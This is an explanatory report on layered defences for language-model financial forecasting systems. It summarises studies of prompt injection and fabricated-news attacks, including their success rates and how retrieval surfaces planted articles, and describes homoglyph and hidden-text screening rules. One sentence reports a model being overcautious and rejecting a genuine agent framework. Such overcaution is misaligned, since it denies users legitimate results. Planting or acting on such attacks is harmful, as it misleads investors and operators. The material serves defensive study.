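# Layered defences for financial forecasting systems built on language models

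## How a financial forecasting pipeline works and how it can be corrupted

A financial forecasting system built on a language model answers questions about markets, such as how far a share price will move over the next week. The system searches news, company filings and price data for evidence. The language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and write text, then reads the evidence, reasons over it and returns a number. Some people treat this forecast as one opinion among several, while others let a program turn it into an order to buy or sell. The forecasting pipeline includes every step from collecting data and news to producing the forecast and making any trade based on it.

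Much of what enters the pipeline comes from the open web, where almost anyone can publish. In prompt injection, an attacker adds text to the input that contains new instructions for the model. In information injection, an attacker places false but ordinary-looking information, with no instructions in it, where the system will read it as evidence. No defence that researchers have tested stops every attack, so operators can combine several in layers. Each layer has its own place in the pipeline and its own way of failing, and an attack that gets past one may still fail at another.

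### From the question to the trade

Larkmoor Instruments, a company invented for this example, makes industrial sensors. On a Monday evening, an operator asks for a forecast of the return on Larkmoor's shares over the next five trading days. The news archive holds a few dozen genuine items about the company and one fabricated report that Larkmoor's largest customer has cancelled its contract.

The system collects its material before it receives a question. Price data usually consists of each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the number of shares traded, together with indicators computed from them. News comes from web crawlers or commercial search services. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that the indexes of those services include paid press-release wires, syndicated feeds and low-reputation outlets alongside the major publishers. Declared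 publication dates can also be unreliable. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found dates from 1995 to 2029 among 17.4 million articles that a crawler had gathered between June 2024 and September 2025, so they used the time of the crawl instead.

Lu and Zhang's system, which follows a design that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, illustrates the middle of the pipeline. The model first writes five search queries. For Larkmoor, these might cover earnings, orders, customers, competitors and demand for sensors. A retriever then converts each query and article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the 20 articles whose lists most closely match those of the queries. It considers only articles collected before the forecast date. Some retrievers also match keywords.

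Next the model rates each article's relevance to the question from 1 to 6, and the system keeps up to ten that score at least 4. The rating measures only relevance, so an invented story about Larkmoor's main customer can score as well as a true one. The model summarises each remaining article in at most eight bullet points. It then writes out reasons for and against an outcome, weighs them and gives a forecast. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the system repeats this last step five times and reports the median. The median protects against one unusual run, but much less against a false report, because all five runs read the same summaries.

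Other systems search more widely. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two that rank near the top of ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents (copies of a model that choose their own searches) each make a forecast, and a supervisor replaces their average only when its confidence is high. xAI's Grok system averages eight independent forecasts and has no supervisor. By contrast, a single-retrieval forecaster reads five passages once and answers once.

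The last step turns a number into an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe a trading agent as a function that takes a day's market data and text and returns four things: an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, a price at which to take profit and a price at which to cut losses. Their test agent did all of this in one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024. A forecaster that returns only a percentage needs a separate rule. Suppose Larkmoor's operator buys 100 shares when the forecast exceeds +1%, sells the 300 shares already in the account when it falls below −1%, and otherwise does nothing. With invented figures, the two possible Mondays look like this:

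| Step | Without the fabricated report | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Five genuine passages | Four genuine passages and the false report |
| Five sampled returns | +0.4%, +0.9%, +1.3%, +1.6%, +2.2% | −2.6%, −2.1%, −1.8%, −0.9%, +0.5% |
| Median | +1.3% | −1.8% |
| Order | Buy 100 shares | Sell 300 shares |

### Data integrity and reasoning integrity

Data integrity means that the facts and numbers that reach the model are true, unaltered and correctly dated. Reasoning integrity means that the forecast follows from the evidence under the operator's rules, and that no outsider supplied those rules or chose what the forecast emphasises. An attack can compromise either one without affecting the other.

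In the Larkmoor example, the model's reasoning may be faultless, and only data integrity has failed. A company that loses its largest customer will probably be worth less, and a careful human analyst who believed the report would also lower the forecast. According to Wang and Saxena, such attacks are strong because the operator has told the agent to treat news as evidence and act on it, and plausible false news fits that instruction exactly. An auditor who looks for a broken step in the model's reasoning will not find one.

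Now suppose that every item about Larkmoor is genuine, but a web page among the retrieved documents has led the model to treat any rise in a company's inventories as a reason to sell. Larkmoor's inventories did rise, because it is preparing to fill a large order. A fact-checker would approve every number, but reasoning integrity has failed because the forecast relies on a decision rule the operator never wrote. Prompt injection is the obvious way to cause this, but an attacker who can edit the system's stored instructions or notes can also do it.

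True facts selected to mislead are harder to classify. An outsider might republish and promote a lawsuit against Larkmoor, a manager's departure and a weak quarter, all real and correctly dated, until they crowd the company's record order book out of the retrieved passages. Wang and Saxena include selective evidence among the five techniques in their attack benchmark. It belongs under reasoning integrity because each item passes any test of truth, alteration or date, and the harm comes from emphasis that an outsider supplied. It could also be called a data failure, since the evidence as a whole no longer represents the company. Under the reasoning classification, a defender has to ask what evidence is missing and how much weight the model gave to the rest. Presentation alone can also have an effect. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment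 in which a rival shifted pricing agents' prices by changing how market data appeared to them, while leaving every number intact.

Some cases that look similar do break data integrity, such as a genuine article with one altered figure or a true article from last year with this week's date on it.

The two failures can also happen one after the other. Many agents keep a memory, which is a set of notes saved between sessions. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional case in which an altered headline reaches an agent on the first day, becomes a stored belief about a company, and influences orders on the third and fifth days. If Larkmoor's forecaster saves a note that the customer has left, next week's forecast may start from that note even after the publisher has withdrawn the story.

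### What different attackers can do

The weakest attacker in this literature can only publish. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, the attacker knows only the forecasting question and the direction in which the forecast should move. They cannot see the model, the retriever or the search queries, and they get no feedback. Lu and Zhang study nearly the same attacker, who may or may not know which model is in use. Wang and Saxena's attacker needs only a public social media account. Such an attacker controls the subject, timing and number of the articles, but cannot make the system retrieve them or change genuine coverage. Even so, Zhang and Stadie found that one article, once a model had read it, reversed most of the forecasts that had disagreed with it.

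An attacker who can alter a feed is in a stronger position. Such an attacker could hijack a news agency's account or change prices between the data vendor and the forecaster, and the false data would then arrive under a name the system has good reason to trust. Wang and Saxena do not test this kind of attacker and treat their results as a lower bound on what one could achieve.

Other attackers work inside the system. Someone who can write to its memory can plant false information that no later search will correct, and someone who can edit its ledger can make it misjudge how many shares it holds. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a review of 15 academic trading designs, cites TradeTrap, a set of experiments on U.S. stocks that disturbed four internal components of trading agents, including the ledger and the execution of orders. The review also covers agents that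 an attacker controls, whose trades become price data for everyone else's agents. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts earlier, with the corruption of training data, and counts seventeen types of attack across the life of a financial AI system.

Most measurements of attacks on news-reading forecasters involve an attacker who can only publish. High success rates for such a weak attacker are worrying for operators, because anyone with more access can do at least as much. But a defence that works against this attacker may not work against one with more access. For example, a rule that ignores unknown websites may stop a fabricated blog post about Larkmoor but not the same claim from a hijacked news agency.

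### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the percentage of attacked runs in which the system makes a different decision than it would have made without the attack. If Larkmoor's forecaster would normally buy 100 shares but does something else in seven of ten attacked runs, the rate is 70%. In their attack benchmark, Wang and Saxena compare both the action and the number of shares, so an attack that cut the purchase to 60 shares would count as a success.

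The reversal rate is the share of forecasts originally opposed to the attacker's direction that switch to it under attack. Suppose an attacker wants lower forecasts on 100 questions. Without the attack, 60 forecasts point up and 40 point down. With it, 45 of the 60 point down, so the reversal rate is 45/60, or 75%. If the other 40 don't change, and the decision is simply the direction, the attack success rate is 45/100, or 45%. Percentages from different papers may therefore have different denominators and not be directly comparable.

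Interpreting an attack's reversal rate also requires knowing how often forecasts change by chance. Zhang and Stadie ran the same system twice on stock questions with no false article, using three inexpensive 2026 models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash). About 17% of the forecasts that opposed the attacker's chosen direction in the first run switched to it in the second. A reversal rate of 20% under attack would therefore be barely above chance in that setting.

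The corresponding measure for defences is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items or unattacked runs that a defence blocks or alters. A filter that discards 50 of 1,000 genuine articles has a false-positive rate of 5%. Even at this low rate, if the archive also contains one fabricated article and the filter catches it, 50 of the 51 discarded articles are genuine.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. For one question, it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose the question is whether Larkmoor's shares will be higher after five days, and they are. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09, but if an attacker pushes the forecast down to 0.2, it scores 0.64. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

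Lu and Zhang's results show that the score can identify weak forecasters but can fail to reveal an attack. On their 500 questions, prediction-market prices scored 0.074, and their main target, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious prompt, scored 0.184. Always answering 15%, the actual frequency of "yes", would have scored 0.127, so their evidence comes from fairly poor forecasters. When they attacked Qwen2.5-7B with five articles per question, all arguing for "no", its forecasts moved, but its score improved slightly, to 0.177, because most of the questions did resolve to "no". For predicted returns, which are percentages rather than probabilities, Zhang and Stadie instead measure the share of forecasts with the right direction and the size of the error.

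### Two market hoaxes and the arrival of retail agents

False news moved markets long before anyone used language models to trade on it. On 25 August 2000 the distribution company Internet Wire issued a press release in the name of Emulex, a Californian technology firm. The release falsely claimed that Emulex was under investigation, that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate a profit as a loss. Mark Jakob, a former Internet Wire employee, had sent the release by email under an alias. He had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short, a bet that the price would fall, and was losing more than $97,000 on it.

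The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000) set out the timing in its complaint. The release went out at 9:30 a.m. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and over the next 16 minutes investors traded 2.3 million shares while the price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told it the release was false. The shares closed that day at $105.75. Jakob made more than $241,000, first by closing his short position and then by buying at the depressed price. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that he was later sentenced to 44 months in prison and that several news organisations had republished the release. Investors could easily have taken those copies as confirmation. Three language models that Wang and Saxena tested in 2026 sold their whole position after reading the same release.

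The 2013 hoax came from a trusted Twitter account, that of the Associated Press, the American news agency. Hackers took it over on 23 April and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, from 14,697 to 14,554, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Newsday, citing Reuters data, reported that the S&P 500 index briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. In 2018 a grand jury indicted two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, named the Associated Press among their targets.

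The tweet came from the agency's real account, so a check on the publisher's name would have passed it. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* noted that the message never appeared on the agency's news wire, so comparing the tweet with the agency's other output would have raised a doubt.

Since the spring of 2026 ordinary investors have been able to hand such judgements to software. Robinhood (2026), a U.S. brokerage, announced on 27 May that customers could connect AI agents of their choice to a dedicated account, at first for shares only. The agent can use only the money in that account, and the customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Under Robinhood's terms, the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and the customer bears all the risk of their orders. By September Robinhood had reported more than 150,000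 such accounts, according to Wang and Saxena's review of trading designs. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also opened to agents.

Politicians and central bankers responded within weeks. On 23 June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman to ask about investor protection, brokers' duties and market integrity (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They also asked whether existing securities law is sufficient, according to the law firm Orrick (*Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities*, 2026).

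The Bank of England worries that many AI agents will respond to the same signal in the same way at once. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that this could cause a "market meltdown", as The Next Web reported in *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). The bank is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features make agents herd, and the three are considering market-wide circuit breakers, according to Computer Weekly. By contrast, U.S. bank supervisors have for now left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the model risk guidance they issued in April 2026, as Ren and colleagues point out.

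## What false news does to a forecast

### Injected instructions and false evidence

Most security tests of language models measure whether injected instructions can take control of the model. A model that passes may still trade on a false report. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena compared the two threats in a study of about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 U.S. stocks. They used a GPT-4o-mini agent that followed price trends, and in each attacked run they added one text to its ordinary news. False reports (information injection) changed the decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, and injected instructions (prompt injection) changed it in 14% of 3,000.

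Invented facts about a company worked best, succeeding 79% of the time. Fabricated panels of technical indicators reached 65%, claims of agreement among several sources 62%, selective evidence 53% and vague statements about market sentiment 51%. The most effective kind of prompt injection, written as if by an authority over the agent, reached 23%. The prompt-injection average rises to 16% when attempts to misuse tools this agent didn't have are excluded. The decision never changed in 150 runs with no attack, so chance does not explain the gap between false news and prompt injection.

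Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the task the operator has given the agent. The operator prompts it to follow the trend, hold one position at a time and return an order in a fixed format. An injected instruction to abandon this task conflicts with the prompt, and the model usually keeps to the prompt. A false report of misconduct by a chief executive doesn't conflict with the prompt, because the operator wants the agent to act on news. Training a model to follow its operator more faithfully could therefore reduce prompt injection without reducing information injection.

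Two other studies suggest that the size of the gap depends on the system. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models web pages that promoted products with fabricated evidence. Instructions hidden in a page succeeded in 0.3% of cases, while three visible pages that cited one another succeeded in 37%. Those conditions differ in more than one way. In a cleaner comparison, where only the hidden text changed, false facts succeeded in 2.4% of cases and instructions in 0.3%. For the most vulnerable model, Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 18% and 2%.

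Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, found no clear gap between the effects of false news and injected instructions. They attacked a multi-agent trading system built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, using data on four stocks and Bitcoin from the first quarter of 2026, and manipulated 10% of the items it read. Of the decisions that could move to the attacker's side, false news moved 19% to 22%, and instructions added to genuine social media posts moved 24% to 30%, a difference that chance could explain. The false news went to one agent and the instructions to another, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the attack type from the effect of where it entered. Even so, the result shows that an operator can't assume a trading prompt will make injected instructions harmless.

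### The stock and the planned trade

In Wang and Saxena's experiment, the success rate of information injection ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. That gap is wider than the one between the strongest and weakest kinds of false information. The agent's original plan explains part of the variation between stocks. False information changed 68% of decisions for the ten stocks on which the agent planned no trade, compared with 48% for the five it was about to buy.

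The planned trade mattered most for the fabricated indicator panels. They changed 91% of decisions when the agent planned no trade, but only 12% when it planned to buy. Favourable indicators can prompt an unplanned purchase, but they give an agent that already plans to buy no reason to change its decision. Invented facts changed 69% of decisions when the agent planned no trade and 100% when it planned to buy. Each stock had only one planned action on the test date, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the plan from that of the company's size or sector. Microsoft, the stock on which the agent's decisions were most resistant to false news, was one of those it planned not to trade.

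A more cautious trading policy helped only when the agent planned no trade. In a test on five stocks, a different set of false reports changed 70% of the agent's decisions in aggressive mode and 28% in conservative mode. In conservative mode, the agent never changed its decision on the three stocks where it planned no trade, but it changed 70% of its decisions on the two it was about to buy.

When the agent already owned the stock, it was going to sell even without an attack. Bad news led to the same order, so Wang and Saxena counted the attack as a failure. This way of counting success made the agent appear immune in this case too.

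When decisions changed, they mostly changed in the intended direction. In a test of reports about specific events, 543 decisions changed. Of these, 474 matched the trade the report favoured, and in another 60 the agent cancelled a purchase because of bad news. The agent also checked which company a report was about. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, mostly where the two companies were in related businesses.

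### What one article does once the model has read it

Wang and Saxena put the false text directly into the agent's news, so their results don't show how often a search would have found it. Zhang and Stadie, writing in November 2026, measured exposure and compliance separately. Exposure is the share of runs in which the false article reaches the model. Compliance, measured by the reversal rate, is how often the forecast follows the article once the model has read it.

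The experiments used five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20 and the inexpensive GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The 183 stock questions were about a share's return over one or five days, sometimes after an economic event, or the difference between two shares' returns. Another 308 questions, about sports, politics and economic releases, came from ForecastBench and the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. All the questions had yes-or-no answers that were already known. The systems searched frozen archives of news from before each forecast date, so they could not look up the outcome.

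For each question, a model outside the test wrote one article about an invented event that supported the forecast the attacker wanted. The stock articles contained no price figures or forecasts, so the forecaster had to infer the effect on the share price. Zhang and Stadie searched the web to check that no real report of the event existed, and one of them read every article. To be included, each stock article also had to move a separate model's forecast in the intended direction. The stock results therefore describe articles that had already influenced one model, and an attacker who didn't test articles first would probably do worse.

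To measure compliance, the fabricated article was placed first among five passages, above four genuine ones. On the stock questions, it reversed 82% of the forecasts that opposed it from the three inexpensive models, compared with 17% when the same system simply ran again. Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash had the lowest rate, 75%, and Grok 4.20 had the highest, 97%. On the prediction-market questions, the article reversed 74% of opposing forecasts across four models. The rate was lowest for sports, at 51%, and reached 88% for politics. On a further set of 37 stocks, one article reversed 72% of forecasts for the next seven days but 54% of those for the next thirty.

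Any new document might change a forecast, so Zhang and Stadie also tested a genuine article in the same position. On stocks, it changed 22% of decisions, against 64% for the fabricated one, and the typical change in the forecast was 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.0. On prediction markets, the genuine article changed 17% of decisions and the fabricated one 52%. The fabricated article's effect therefore depends partly on its content. But the genuine articles were ordinary news that was not written to answer the question, so the test does not compare false news with equally dramatic true news. A true report of a large fine probably would, and should, move a forecast about as far as an invented one.

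A forecaster can also reverse its forecast without believing the article. Let π be the probability that the report is true, *a* the return to expect if it is true and *b* the return to expect if it is false. The forecast should then be

πa + (1 − π)b.

For Larkmoor, *b* was +1.3%. Suppose losing its largest customer would mean a return of −6%. The forecast becomes negative once π exceeds 1.3/7.3, or about 18%, so a forecaster could think the report was probably false and still predict a fall. Short-term forecasts are often close to zero, so a high reversal rate is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems.

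Two of Zhang and Stadie's results suggest that the models nevertheless gave the article too much weight. On 83 questions where the original forecast went against the attacker's aim and was large enough to act on, one article reversed 76% of forecasts. For one single-retrieval system, another model read the explanations that accompanied the forecasts and judged that 95% gave the invented event as a reason, while only 6% expressed any doubt that it had happened.

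### Whether the system finds the article

For the exposure tests, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive and let each system search as usual. On 60 stock questions, a single-retrieval forecaster found it in 17% of runs. Its retriever matches keywords and meaning, then a second model picks the best five passages from the top twenty. The fabricated article competes for those five places with everything else published about the company. On the full set of 183 questions, the same retriever found the article in 15% of runs, while four others found it in 2% to 4%. Keyword matching and reranking both favour an article about exactly the right company and event.

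Retrieval can also miss the fabricated article when there is a lot of genuine coverage. On prediction-market questions about whether a price would pass a certain level, the single-retrieval system found the fabricated article in only 5% of cases, because many genuine price reports in the archive ranked above it.

The rebuilt versions of two deployed systems found the article far more often. The AIA Forecaster's ten agents each make up to six searches with their own queries. One agent may search for news about earnings, another about regulators and a third about competitors, so a false story that one query misses is likely to match another. At least one agent found the article in 88% of runs. In the Grok system, the article turned up in the searches for at least one of the eight forecasts in 90% of runs. If ten searches each had an independent 17% chance of finding the article, the chance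 that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Real searches overlap, which lowers the chance, but each agent also makes more than one, which raises it.

These high rates come from archives of about 3,000 to 4,500 passages. A fabricated article on the live web would compete with many more passages. Zhang and Stadie did not test this because it would have required publishing false financial news.

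The table shows their results on stock questions. The Grok system used Grok 4.20, and the other two used the three inexpensive models.

| System | Runs in which the search found the article | Reversal with the article placed in the evidence | Reversal with the system's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 17% | 80% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 54% | 33% |
| Grok system | 90% | 93% | 41% |

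The single-retrieval forecaster and the AIA Forecaster have the same reversal rate in the last column, but for different reasons. If *e* is exposure, *c* the reversal rate when the system finds the article and *f* the rate when it doesn't, the overall rate is

ec + (1 − e)f.

For this single-retrieval forecaster, *c* was 76% and *f* was 20%. With *e* at 17%, the formula gives about 30%, close to the measured 33%. More than half of that 30% comes from runs in which the article never reached the system and the forecast changed by chance.

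In the AIA Forecaster, most of the 33% comes from the article. Its compliance is lower because each agent reads about 22 passages instead of five, so the false one makes up less of the evidence, and because a run counts as exposed even if only one of the ten agents found the article. The Grok system used a more compliant model. In one run, it first forecast a five-day gain of 1.4% for Disney, then a loss of 2.4% after its search found a fabricated report of a regulatory fine.

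*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack on an agent that traded Bitcoin. Even when 69% of the items the agent retrieved were fabricated, only 27% of its decisions changed. The attackers refined their false news according to how the agent reacted. They could also alter the agent's own instructions, which an attacker who can only publish could not do. The 27% is a share of all decisions, including any where the agent had already planned to do what the false news suggested.

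### What more articles add

In September 2026 Lu and Zhang measured how the effect grows with the number of false articles, on 500 ForecastBench questions with known outcomes. They used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For a Qwen2.5-7B forecaster with a standard prompt, they added articles that argued for "yes" and counted how many forecasts below 50% rose above it:

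| Fabricated articles per question | Forecasts that crossed 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |

One false article raised the average forecast by 13 percentage points, nearly half the 27-point rise from ten. Some of this movement was not caused by the attacker's argument. When Lu and Zhang ran the system again with no attack, about 12% of forecasts crossed 50%. Five balanced articles on the same topic pushed 30% of the low forecasts above 50%, because these small models tended to raise their forecasts whenever they read more news. Five slanted articles pushed 74% above 50%, so the slant itself accounts for about 44 percentage points.

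The fabricated articles' share of the evidence also mattered. Where they made up at least three quarters of what the model read, the average forecast rose by 39 points. This helps to explain why they had a larger effect on a second version of the forecaster, which Lu and Zhang had built to be better calibrated, meaning that the events it gives a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. In its prompt, they stressed how rarely such events occur and instructed it to be sceptical of speculative reports. It also kept at most five articles instead of ten, and required a relevance score of at least 5 instead of 4. Without an attack, its Brier score was better than the standard version's, 0.184 against 0.250. But five fabricated articles moved its forecasts by 22 points beyond the effect of balanced articles, compared with 18 for the standard version.

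The stricter relevance rule had removed mostly genuine news, because fabricated articles written for the question scored 5.8 for relevance on average and genuine ones 3.4. As a result, an average of 3.7 of the five articles that the careful version read were fabricated, compared with 4.1 of ten for the standard version. Lu and Zhang changed the prompt and the relevance rule together, so they can't be sure that the larger share of fabricated articles caused the difference. But that explanation fits their other results, so an operator who tightens a relevance filter to improve accuracy may also make an attack more effective.

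Zhang and Stadie found that reading three fabricated articles reversed the model's confident forecasts no more often than reading one did (76% in both cases). Extra articles did help the attack get past the search, but mainly when they differed. Using eight near-copies instead of one article raised exposure only from 21% to 28%, while using four articles that covered the same event from different angles raised it from 25% to 59%. Lu and Zhang's articles also took different angles, which may be one reason their numbers kept rising. In a study of product recommendations, Chen and colleagues likewise found that success rose with the number of distinct sources but not when the same source was repeated.

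Adding unrelated genuine news does little to weaken the effect of a false report. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the agent's feed for three stocks, and the attack still succeeded every time. But the added headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim.

Forecasters were more likely to predict a move large enough to act on even when the false articles contradicted each other. On 41 stock questions, Zhang and Stadie gave single-retrieval forecasters two fabricated articles that pointed in opposite directions. The share of forecasts too small to act on fell from 68% without an attack to 31% with both articles. For Texas Instruments, one system forecast a gain of 4.0% when the favourable article came first and a loss of 6.5% when the order was reversed. An attacker who publishes both articles loses control of the forecast's direction, but the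 operator can still get a confident forecast based on an invented event.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

If these failures came from weak reasoning, better models should gradually remove them. Wang and Saxena tested this by repeating five of their strongest attacks on three OpenAI models, with five stocks each:

| Model | Invented facts | Sentiment | Fabricated indicators | Claimed agreement | All five attacks |
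|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o completely resisted the fabricated indicators and the claims of agreement. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real indicators in its prompt, which contradicted the false texts. Nothing in the prompt contradicted the invented facts, and they changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did better on invented facts but worse on fabricated indicators. The invented facts changed none of its decisions on the two stocks it did not own, but they changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions on the three it did own. The individual percentages are rough because there were so few stocks and attacks, but they show no steady improvement from one model to the next.

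The results are more encouraging for product recommendations, where Chen and colleagues found that the larger model in a family was usually harder to mislead. False pages misled DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 9% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 21% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's product, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 12.5% of cases. However, Sonnet was overcautious in a separate test on software add-ons, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything.

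The same Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less resistant to false market news. In most of Wang and Saxena's experiments, a label marked the added text as adversarial, and Sonnet changed none of its decisions. When the text instead appeared as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed, Sonnet changed 46% of them. The other three models tested this way, all small and cheap, changed 60% to 72%. False news may be harder to resist because a model can compare an unknown product with established ones it knows from training, but has no such background for an event that supposedly happened this morning.

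Stronger models can become better at noticing contradictions within the evidence, but they cannot learn from their training whether a later event took place. Zhang and Stadie asked all five of their models about some 20 events from 2026 without letting them search, and every model answered "unknown" each time. Asking models whether a passage is fabricated does not solve this, because those tested also flagged nearly half of the genuine passages. A better model could still give an unconfirmed report less weight (a lower π in the formula for Larkmoor) or look for confirmation before it forecasts. But a search can only help if it finds an account from someone who knows what happened.

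None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. Zhang and Stadie tested the most recent models, but three of their five were inexpensive ones. No one has yet measured how much weight today's best models would give to a single unconfirmed report.

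## Screening inputs by rules and by anomaly detection

The first layer of a forecasting pipeline checks items before the model uses them as evidence. Fixed rules test whether an item is well formed and agrees with data the operator already holds. Anomaly detectors score how unusual an item looks and flag scores above a threshold. Both can stop inputs that an attacker has damaged or disguised, but they are much less effective against an ordinary-looking report of an event that never happened.

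### Fixed rules for text and prices

Most rules take little compute to run, and they give the same result every time for the same input. The table shows what the main ones would do for Larkmoor.

| Rule | An input it stops | An input it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alike characters | A headline with foreign letters in Larkmoor's name | A false headline in ordinary letters |
| Keep only text that readers can see | A hidden sentence about layoffs | A visible false sentence about layoffs |
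| Check fields and units | Revenue in thousands of dollars in a field for millions | A wrong figure in the right unit |
| Check ranges | A closing price above the day's high | A false price within the day's range |
| Check timestamps | An article with next week's date | An old story under a plausible new date |
| Match the company | A report about an unrelated firm called Larkmoor Foods | A false report about Larkmoor Instruments |
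| Compare vendors | A price 2% above another vendor's | An error that both vendors copied from one supplier |

Besides standard software settings, the character rule needs a table of look-alike characters or a check that flags words with letters from two alphabets. Unicode, the standard for encoding characters, assigns different numbers to the Latin "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, and its normalisation forms do not merge them.

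Range checks can remove true prices. During the Emulex hoax, false news drove the company's real share price down 59% in 16 minutes. A rule that deleted any fall of more than 30% would have hidden the crash from a forecaster. A better rule holds an extreme price, and any order that depends on it, until a second vendor confirms the price.

Comparing prices from two vendors shows whether they disagree, but not which price is wrong. With three vendors, the system can use the median. Some vendors adjust past prices for dividends and share splits and others do not, so the system also has to put prices on the same basis before comparing them.

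The trading agent that Wang and Saxena tested already did part of the company matching, since it mostly ignored reports about the wrong company. But the two most effective false reports named no company, and the agent assumed they were about whichever stock it was considering. A rule requiring reports to name a company would have blocked both, though an attacker could easily get around it by adding the name. When Wang and Saxena did this, both reports still changed every decision on all 15 stocks.

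### What two missing rules cost a trading system

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured what can happen when a system neither replaces look-alike characters nor removes hidden text. The simulated system traded ten large U.S. stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. Each day, a neural network forecast the next price of each stock. A language model matched news headlines to companies, and FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, rated the headlines as good or bad news. The system combined the forecasts and ratings and placed its orders when the market next opened. Without an attack, it returned 19.2% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% when it used prices alone.

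Rizvani and colleagues simulated two attacks in which someone outside the system altered the headlines about one stock on one day. The first replaced letters in the company's name with look-alikes from another alphabet. The second added a negative phrase that the page's formatting hid from readers. Running both attacks for each stock and day gave about 8,000 simulations.

The look-alike letters stopped the system from matching 99% of 6,012 headlines to their companies, so it missed that day's news about the stock. This lowered the return over the whole period by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000 on the system's starting capital of $1 million. The hidden text reversed the rating of 66% of headlines and lowered the return by an average of 3.2 points. In the worst case, each method lowered the return by 17.7 points. The system still made money on average, so its owner would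 have had little reason to suspect an attack.

One day could matter this much because a missed or mistaken trade changed how much cash the system had for later trades. The effect also depended partly on luck, and one attack on Nvidia's headlines raised the return by 4.6 points. Both methods did the most damage on Tesla on 28 February 2024, and by the same amount. The size of the loss therefore depended more on which trade the attack disrupted than on how it altered the headline, and the averages could be quite different for another system or period.

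Stronger models gave partial protection. The team replaced FinBERT with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Look-alike letters then lowered the share of correctly matched headlines only from 97% to 88%, because o3 often recognised the foreign letters. With GPT-5, the share fell from 95% to 50%. Hidden text reversed 40% of o3's ratings and 43% of GPT-5's.

A simple rule did better than any of these models. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that changed the look-alikes back into Latin letters, which undid every attack of that kind in less than a tenth of a second per headline. However, they built it to reverse the substitutions used in their own attack, and an attacker could choose others. For example, a vertical bar can stand in for a lower-case "l", but a rule that replaced every bar would damage genuine headlines that use it as a separator.

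A page can also hide a phrase in several ways, using its code, size or colour. The safest approach is to compare the page's code with what a browser displays, and Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news vendors keep both. Operators can't rely on their software to remove hidden text, because only one of four popular tools for collecting web pages, newspaper3k, did so. Scrapy, Beautiful Soup and Cheerio left it in, and none of the four normalised characters by default.

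Neither rule helps against fluent rewording, which contains no foreign letters or hidden phrases. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated, natural-sounding text misled financial language models such as FinBERT in 93.4% of attacks.

### Small changes to number series

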